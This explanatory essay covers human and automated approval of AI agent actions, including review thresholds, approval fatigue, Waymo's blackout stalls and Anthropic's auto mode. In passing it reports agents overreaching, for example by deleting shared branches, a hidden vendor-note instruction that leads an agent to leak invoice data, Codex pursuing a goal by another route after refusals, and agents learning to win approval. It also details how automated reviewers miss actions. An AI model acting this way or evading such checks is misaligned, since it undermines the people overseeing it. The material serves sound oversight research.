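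Denying a request when nobody answers is safe only if doing nothing is safe. A truck on a freeway, for example, can't just stop. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told a US senator that Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, requires that a missing answer not affect the truck's safety. If no answer comes, the truck is supposed to perform a safe maneuver on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

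### What a full queue does to the threshold

In the threshold formula, 1 − *c*/*L*, the cost of a review was $2 for the clerk's time. In a busy queue, each request also delays the others. An extra request adds about 18 minutes to the payments' combined waiting time when there are 100 requests a day, and nearly 13 hours when there are 150.

Suppose each minute of waiting costs the company one cent in late fees and annoyed suppliers. At 100 requests a day, a review costs $2.18 with waiting included, and the threshold falls only from 0.96 to 0.956. At 150 a day, a review costs $9.65 and the threshold falls to 0.81. But a lower threshold means fewer requests and a shorter queue, which reduces the cost of a review, so 0.81 would then be too low. The company has to find a threshold that is right for the queue it produces.

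Bartolucci and Vivo solve a similar problem for people who check drafts written by AI. In their model, a reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the risk that it contains an error, and checks it only if the risk is above

*θ*/(*κK*)

where *θ* is what an hour of the reviewer's time costs everyone else in the queue, *K* is the loss from an error that gets through, and *κ* is how quickly checking removes errors. When the queue grows, *θ* rises, so the reviewer lets more drafts through unread and spends less time on the ones she does read.

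In one of the model's worked cases, risky drafts become more common while tasks keep arriving at the same rate. Checking them takes more time, the queue gets longer, and the minimum risk at which a draft gets checked rises from about 11 percent to 33 percent. Checking time for a draft with a 40 percent chance of containing an error falls from about 40 minutes to about six. The reviewer in the model spends less time on such a draft because that is the best use of her time, not because she is tired or careless.

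This result depends on the assumption that waiting does harm. If an invoice isn't due for 30 days, the company has no reason to lower its threshold on a busy Monday. The calculation also assumes an ideal reviewer, and the sizes of the effects come from numbers that Bartolucci and Vivo chose for illustration.

### When more requests mean fewer catches

We have assumed so far that the clerk reviews her hundredth request as well as her first. Real reviewers may pay less attention after many routine requests, which is called approval fatigue.

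Turan's simulation shows what could follow. It uses the 125 coding-agent actions, which Turan labeled by hand: 42 safe, 52 that need approval and 31 that should be blocked. A language model, with some fixed rules for clear cases, gives each action a risk score, and the system escalates those above a cutoff. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity *C*. After that, the catch rate at review number *ℓ* is

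1 − 0.02 × (*ℓ* − *C*)

until it reaches 20 percent, where it stays. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches everything up to the 50th request, 60 percent at the 70th, and 20 percent from the 90th on.

| Reviewer's capacity | Escalation rate with least harm | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the system escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
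| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A system that rarely asks for approval will take some dangerous actions without review, but asking too often leads the reviewer to approve them. Each extra request might stop a dangerous action, but it also uses attention the reviewer needs for later requests. Past a certain point, extra requests let through more dangerous actions than they stop.

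The same curve applies to the invoice company. Suppose the clerk has a capacity of 100 and wrong payments can come at any point in her day. At a threshold of 0.96, she sees about 40 wrong payments and catches all of them. At 0.97, she gets 50 more requests and sees about 41 wrong payments, but catches only about 35. The software could avoid most of this loss by giving her the lowest scores first, so that the extra requests come last and don't distract her from the worse ones.

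These results come from a simulation in which no person reviewed anything. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and the result that full escalation is worse than a middle rate follows largely from that assumption. The 64 to 72 percent range is an even weaker guide to practice, because two-thirds of the test actions count as dangerous. Turan chose hard cases on purpose, whereas most of what a real agent does is routine, so the best request rate for ordinary work is probably far lower. The labels are also one person's judgments, and the three simulated reviewers agreed with each other only moderately. The simulation does show that a company can't assume a stricter threshold is safer without knowing how its own reviewers perform as requests increase.

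### The San Francisco blackout

Queue formulas usually assume that requests arrive independently. If all 100 of the clerk's requests arrived at 9 a.m., the average wait would be about two and a half hours instead of five minutes. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, had a similar surge of requests on December 20, 2025.

That Saturday, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests". The backlog delayed answers and added to congestion on already jammed streets. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission,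 Waymo said that a car with a pending request waits until someone deals with it.

Waiting is a sensible default for one car at a confusing intersection, but a bad one for hundreds of cars at once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. Waymo's filing places only 829 vehicles in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., so the SFCTA figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

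Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, called the stalls an "operational management failure." The cars stopped and requested human input when unsure, as their designers intended, but too many did so at the same time.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. It then changed the rule and began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This could reduce requests in two ways. A car that knows about the outage has better evidence about what a dark light means, so its confidence may rise because its judgment has improved. Or Waymo may require less confidence before a car goes, which shortens the queue by removing some human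 checks, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. Waymo doesn't distinguish between the two in its account.

After Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again on July 4, 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for tougher standards during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). It isn't clear whether a backlog of requests contributed that time.

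### Staffing and secrecy

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives more than four million miles a week. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, which his office published, Waymo says that an answer normally takes seconds, that requests per mile have fallen over time, and that the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before anyone responds.

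These figures are weak evidence of how often the cars request help. If an answer took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 8,400 requests an hour. The fleet drives roughly 24,000 miles in that time, so the staffing would be enough for one request every three miles, but it would also be consistent with one every 300 miles and agents who are mostly idle. The difference matters a great deal in a blackout, because agents who are already busy most of the time have almost no capacity for extra requests.

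Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request remote help, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. Waymo called the number a trade secret. May Mobility replied that its rate changes constantly and that figures from different companies aren't comparable. The second point is reasonable, since one company may count a question about a dirty seat and another may not. Regulators could address this by writing a common definition of what counts as a request.

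Waymo has also withheld details of the blackout. In January its representative declined to tell officials how many cars had stalled or when, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March, the company wouldn't disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or its ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Nobody outside Waymo can work out whether the next outage would go better without knowing the request rate, the time per answer and the number of agents available that evening.

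### Whether requests become rare

Waymo expects its request rate to keep falling as its software improves. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a mathematical theory of when an agent can learn to ask less without becoming dangerous. In its model, an agent faces a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Some mistakes are irreparable catastrophes, so the agent can't learn by trial and error.

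The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run has to approach the mentor's. This is a stricter standard than requiring the average risk per step to shrink, because small risks add up over a long run. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one.

The first result is that if the agent's request rate falls toward zero, in the worst case it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent work out the right action in the next. There are more regions than requests, so the agent has to guess in most of them. An invoice agent would be in this position if every supplier had its own arbitrary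 rules and new suppliers kept appearing.

Requests can become rare under extra conditions. One condition, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, is that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This isn't sufficient, because the negative result holds even with it. The mentor's way of deciding must also belong to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn from examples. For some families, the situations must also not be concentrated too narrowly on particular cases. Even then, the guarantee is worth little unless the mentor is almost always safe, since the agent only learns to do about as well as the mentor.

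The agent that achieves this mostly follows the rule that has best matched the mentor so far. Now and then it asks the mentor at random, which keeps the rule accurate and mistakes infrequent. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take, which keeps the remaining mistakes small.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions permanently change what they face later. It proves that such an agent can come close to the mentor's overall performance, not just avoid disaster, while its request rate still falls to zero.

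The guaranteed fall in the request rate can be extremely slow. In the 2024 paper, the upper limit on that rate shrinks roughly as the number of steps to the power −1/(4*n* + 2), where *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Halving the limit takes 64 times as many steps when *n* is 1, and more than four trillion times as many when *n* is 10. Real agents may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

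The total work can also grow while the rate of requests falls. In the one-number case, an agent that runs for 64 times as long may make half as many requests per step but 32 times as many in total. Waymo's requests per mile could fall while its growing fleet needed more people to answer them. An agent that asks about unfamiliar situations will also ask a lot when the world changes suddenly. On the night of the blackout, the whole fleet met the same unfamiliar situation at the same time. The theory doesn't cover such a surge, because its mentor answers every request immediately and judges the last one as accurately as the first.

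## How well people judge the requests they receive

Real reviewers are less reliable than the mentor in that theory. The invoice clerk's 40 percent catch rate was assumed, but three experiments from 2026 measured how often people refuse an AI agent's harmful or unauthorized actions. The rates ranged from about 5 to 76 percent, depending on what the reviewers saw and how many requests they had already answered. Psychologists and engineers had found several reasons why reviewers miss bad requests long before AI agents existed.

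### Automation bias, alarm fatigue and rare targets

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes. Early research on it concerned settings such as aircraft cockpits, where an operator may overlook a fault because the automation didn't report it, or follow automated advice that other instruments contradict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence of similar habits among people who use AI. Some take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers assume that an agent will do what its plan describes. People are also more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The invoice clerk is exposed to this with every request because her queue shows the agent's proposal first.

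Alarm fatigue is the hospital version of approval fatigue. Staff stop noticing alarms because there are so many and most are false or unimportant. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every monitor alarm in one medical center's adult intensive care units for 31 days. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8 percent false.

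Drew and colleagues also describe a hospital patient's death that received press attention in 2010. Several low-heart-rate alarms sounded before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. A federal investigation concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

Counting alarms doesn't show how much they wear people down. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly staff in three Swedish emergency departments confirmed 396,011 alarms. The median was 11 seconds for the most serious alarms, and it took an extra 128 alarms an hour to add one second. For minor alarms the median was 132 seconds, and fewer than five extra alarms an hour added a second. The staff seem to have saved their attention for the most serious alarms. They could do this because the monitors ranked alarms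 by severity, which an approval queue may not do. A quick confirmation also doesn't prove that anyone judged the patient's condition correctly.

People also tend to miss things that they rarely find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did. Targets can be even rarer in real searches. Only three or four in 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

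Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People remained about as good at telling targets from other things but wanted more evidence before reporting one. The researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true shift may be somewhat smaller than the measured average.

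This shift can be a sensible response when wrong payments are rare. Suppose the clerk forms an impression of how suspicious each payment is. Her impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for right payments and on 2 for wrong ones. If half the payments in her queue are wrong, she makes the fewest errors by rejecting everything above 1. She then catches 84 percent of the wrong payments and rejects 16 percent of the right ones. If only a tenth are wrong, the cutoff with the fewest errors rises to 2.1, and she catches only 46 percent of the wrong payments.

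A clerk who tries to be right as often as possible will miss more mistakes when mistakes are rare. The company doesn't want this if a missed mistake costs $50 and a wrongly rejected payment costs $10. With those costs and a tenth of payments wrong, the best cutoff is 1.3, which catches 76 percent of wrong payments and rejects 10 percent of right ones. Telling the clerk what each kind of error costs may therefore help.

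The confidence threshold affects how rare mistakes are in her queue. In the earlier example, raising it from 0.96 to 0.99 cut the share of wrong payments among her requests from 40 percent to just under 10. A higher threshold could therefore lower the share of mistakes she catches, even if she never got tired.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied mind wandering in 60 people who searched for rare or common targets, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If they are right, knowing the consequences of a mistake won't help a clerk whose mind is wandering.

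The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, such as slowing people down or having them search in pairs. Only occasional bursts of searches in which targets were common, with feedback on each answer, improved detection of rare targets, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images among the real ones didn't improve detection over having two people screen each image.

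### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of the three 2026 experiments. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use its coding agent, Claude Code, in an environment created only for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

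Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. (An automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.)

With so many testers, chance alone would shift the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. Whether the figure applies to ordinary work is much less certain. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Programmers working on their own code have more to lose and know better which commands to expect, though they may also be more rushed.

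Anthropic also had an interest in finding a low human catch rate, because it published the experiment to justify replacing human approval with an automated check as the default in Claude Code. That interest doesn't make the count wrong, but an independent group might have chosen different commands or recruited people working on their own code.

Approval fatigue probably explains part of the drop from 17 to 5 percent. Another part may be that testers who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may have made up more of the group that saw the dangerous command late. The announcement doesn't explain what determined when the command appeared.

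According to the same announcement, people in normal use reject 3 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. This suggests that many users who approve commands with little thought will still engage with a proposal about the work as a whole. The difference doesn't measure how well people spot danger, because many rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted.

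### A simulated day with 18 actions

The people without software backgrounds who supervised Yan's simulated day did much better. Those who reviewed every action refused about 60 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94 percent of the required ones.

The group that wrote standing rules did worse, mainly because most of its rules told the assistant to ask, and people then approved much of the overreach. The table shows how often each group approved the seven overreach actions when asked.

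| Overreach action | Approval rate, reviewing every action | Approval rate, under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
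| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

The 26 "never" and "allow" rules, which applied without asking anyone, stopped two-thirds of the overreach actions they covered. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. When the rule was "ask", people stopped only a third.

Selection could explain some of this, because cautious people who chose "never" for private information got no requests about it, which left more permissive people in the last column. But it can't explain all of it. Even counting everything the "never" rules blocked, 60 percent of overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40 percent among people who reviewed every action.

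Yan's experiment can't show why people approved more after writing rules. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. They reported about as much control as the other groups, although more overreach went ahead in their group.

Choosing "ask" may also have seemed prudent when it wasn't. Both actions that read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without affecting the required work. But 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". When they wrote the rules, they couldn't know that the work wouldn't require these actions. By the time the assistant asked, the action came with a plausible purpose, such as reading bank transactions to help budget for the trip.

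In another group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven overreach actions. These people refused only 54 percent of the overreach, no better than people who judged all 18 actions, so giving people fewer requests didn't make them better judges in a session this short.

The study took about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the gap was similar, at 25 points, among people who had joined before then.

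### Why one catch rate was four times the other

Fatigue can explain only a small part of the gap between 60 and 13.6 percent. Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests, and some of Anthropic's testers had already answered more than 50, but the testers caught only about 17 percent even early in a session.

How often people saw a bad request probably matters more. In the simulated day, more than a third of the actions were overreach, so someone who had just refused a lounge pass had reason to check the travel insurance carefully. The testers saw only one dangerous command in a session of routine ones.

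The two groups also had different jobs. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they had just answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do. The prompts interrupted the testers while they were working on code. The testers also needed expertise to interpret shell commands, which are harder to understand than a request like "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass".

The gap is probably larger than it looks because of what counted as a mistake. One of the mistakes in the simulated day was an unrequested call to the airport, which few people would mind. Excluding that call, people who reviewed every action refused 68 percent of overreach. The testers faced a clearly dangerous command, which should have been easier to refuse than a $12 insurance policy. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

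The two results would lead the invoice company to very different thresholds. With a catch rate of 60 percent, the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.93. With 13.6 percent it gives 0.71, and with 5 percent it gives 0.20, at which the clerk would see almost none of the wrong payments. Her situation falls between the two experiments, because reviewing is her whole job and invoices are readable, but she reviews them all day.

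### Requests that people skip or can't understand

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." Another admitted to reading nothing when working to a three-hour deadline.

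About 77 percent of them check a request more closely if it would write or delete something or give the agent extra privileges, and 64 percent do so if the request is unexpected. This resembles the Swedish staff's quick response to serious alarms. Checking selectively is a reasonable way to save effort, as long as people can tell which requests are serious.

In the same survey, 70 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The respondents were describing their own work, so they may be more careful than Anthropic's testers, but people also tend to overrate their diligence.

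Sometimes a careful reader can't learn much from the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, for example by deleting, overwriting or leaking them. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without individual approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall in both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and the user would have to open the script to judge it.

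These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people have little reason to report the cases where it worked. But they show that many failures involve no judgment. Hospitals have a similar problem. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites evidence of nurses ignoring alarms or inappropriately turning them off.

Even after a correct refusal, an agent may pursue the same goal another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. The researchers recommend that software let users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. If the clerk rejects a duplicate invoice, for example, she presumably doesn't want the agent to pay it in two installments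 either.

### Approval screens that show consequences

A request can also look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer has no reason to object without knowing how the agent made the file.

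The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
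| All that, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the example, the last screen showed the reviewer that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The screen didn't label this as a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the agent's actions with the user's instruction.

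Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The evidence for the final step, stating the consequence, is weaker. After adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the log and the same number with the stated consequence.

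The screen can show a consequence only after a person or program has worked it out. Hossain and colleagues built software that tracks where the contents of each file came from. In a separate test, it missed or couldn't assess 13 of 120 violations. The volunteers saw only correct statements of consequences, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one. A confident but false statement could produce the automation bias that the screen is meant to prevent.

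Fuller screens also take longer to read, and the extra time per catch grows when harmful requests are rare. The last screen took people about 17 seconds longer per request than the first and raised the catch rate by 31 percentage points. When half the requests are harmful, as in the study, that is less than two minutes of extra reading for each additional catch. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and the catch rates stayed the same, each additional catch would take about 15 hours of extra reading and come with roughly 190 more rejections of harmless requests. Catch rates would probably fall, though, because people miss more targets when targets are rare.

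A company could therefore reserve the fuller screen for requests where a mistake would be expensive. For the packaging invoice, even a short note such as "This payment is $40 more than the purchase order, and the difference is freight" would show the clerk at once what to check.

Mitchell and colleagues propose making reviewers do some thinking before they can approve. The clerk might have to record her own decision from the invoice and the order before the software shows her the agent's proposal. This would prevent anchoring but slow her down, and they acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

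### Whether reviewers lose the skill they need

Better screens help only if the reviewer knows what to look for. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents gradually destroys this knowledge. People who delegate a task get less practice at it, so they become worse at recognizing when it has been done badly. They also lose track of what is happening because they watch the work instead of doing it. The better the agent is, the less often they have to step in, and the less prepared they are when they must. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation.

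A clerk who spent ten years entering invoices by hand knows that the packaging supplier charges freight separately and that one contractor always forgets the discount. Her successor, who has only approved the agent's proposals, may never learn these things. The loss of skill could therefore be worse for newcomers than for experts, who at least start with it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor approvals could make agents harder to oversee. If developers use approval as a sign of success in training, a tired reviewer who accepts any fluent explanation rewards the agent for producing more of them. Over time, the agent could get better at winning approval without improving at the task.

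The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes a similar argument about skill and compares human experts with the leading model on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. The experts answer about 65 percent correctly and the model about 94 percent. If their errors were independent, then in cases where only one of them was right, it would be the model about nine times out of ten. An expert who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would usually make things worse. But this is a gap in ability rather than a loss of skill, and it matters less for questions of permission, since the finance director knows which supplier payments she has frozen even if the model knows more science.

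One objection is that people will adapt to supervising agents, as they did to using search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that checking a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long plan and authorizing its actions. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their reply is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents well.

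Better explanations and logs would help people judge requests, but explanations can be wrong and can increase trust when they shouldn't. Hossain and colleagues found that better information more than halved the harmful approvals, but people still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests on the best screen.

The argument is weakest in its evidence about agents. Much of that evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays, and from users' own accounts. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a single session and might have reversed after a night's sleep, so it can't show a lasting loss of skill. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for months and compare them with people who still did some of the work themselves.

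Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, a cheap precaution that a company can take without waiting for that test. If the clerk spent an hour a week processing invoices from scratch, it would cost $40, or eight cents for each of the 500 requests she reviews in a week. That would raise the cost of a review from $2 to $2.08 and lower the threshold only from 0.96 to 0.958.

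## Automated reviewers and other ways to use human attention

Practice and better screens help a clerk judge each request, but a company can also send most of the requests to an automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks another system's actions for a person. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before every action.

Many users had already found ways around those prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything. For these people, auto mode replaced very little human review.

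### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review, as do actions allowed by the user's own narrow rules. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them using the project's version history. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the automated reviewer. Auto mode suspends broad rules such as "allow any Python program" because they would let the most damaging commands skip review.

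The reviewer starts with a fast filter that outputs only "block" or "allow" and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the output is "allow", the action runs. If it is "block", the same model evaluates the action again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second result is final. The slower check can therefore overturn a block but can't stop an action that the filter allowed.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent read. An explanation might mislead the reviewer, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed to a deletion, and a web page might contain malicious instructions. When Anthropic included this material, the reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach. When Anthropic left out the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed less overreach but blocked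 actions that users had plainly asked for.

The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block that command, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

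After a block, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running with no user interface.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic's results from March 2026 show what the slower check gains and loses:

| Test | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
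|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach wrongly allowed (52 tested) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks wrongly allowed (1,000 tested) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose one action in 1,000 is overreach. In 10,000 actions, the slower check then raises about 810 fewer false alarms but misses one more case of overreach. That is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

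After a false alarm, the agent usually retries once without taking any human time, so a company might accept a great many false alarms to save a database. But with the fast filter alone, a session would reach 20 blocks, and return to manual approval, after about 235 harmless actions. With the slower check, that would take about 5,000. OpenAI made a similar choice for the model that reviews finished code at the company. It accepted more misses to get fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a defense that is slow or noisy.

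The 17 percent figure represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be roughly 9 to 30 percent. The 52 cases also include only overreach that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. Overreach that nobody noticed may be harder for a model to spot too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt. The reviewer was good at judging what a command would do but worse at judging whether the user had authorized it.

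Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably worse for people who had been carefully reviewing every action.

### From preview to default

Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments when it released the feature as a research preview, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By August 14, 2026, it was making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

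Part of the evidence for the change came from the experiment with 1,053 testers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. People clicking through prompts therefore added almost nothing, catching about 5 percent of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

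Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

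This comparison can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused, because users chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches to manual approval for work on live infrastructure. If others do the same, the manual group contains more of the sessions in which serious harm is possible. Careful people may also prefer manual approval, which would bias the comparison the other way.

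The percentages also depend on which sessions the software flagged. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, perhaps because they run longer, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode across all sessions. Some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions may also have been allowed by a broad rule the user wrote earlier, so nobody reviewed them at the time.

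In deliberate attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Anthropic cautions that these rates don't apply to ordinary use, where attacks are less malicious.

It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The cost rule supports this advice even if people are poor reviewers. Suppose a change has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 million in damage, and an automated reviewer misses 17 percent of damaging changes. The remaining expected loss is $170. A person who catches only 5 percent of the damaging changes it misses saves $8.50 on average, more than the $2 cost of a review.

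### How OpenAI's agents ask

OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run commands but has no network access by default. Codex must ask for approval to go beyond those limits. With Auto-review, a separate model answers the request instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

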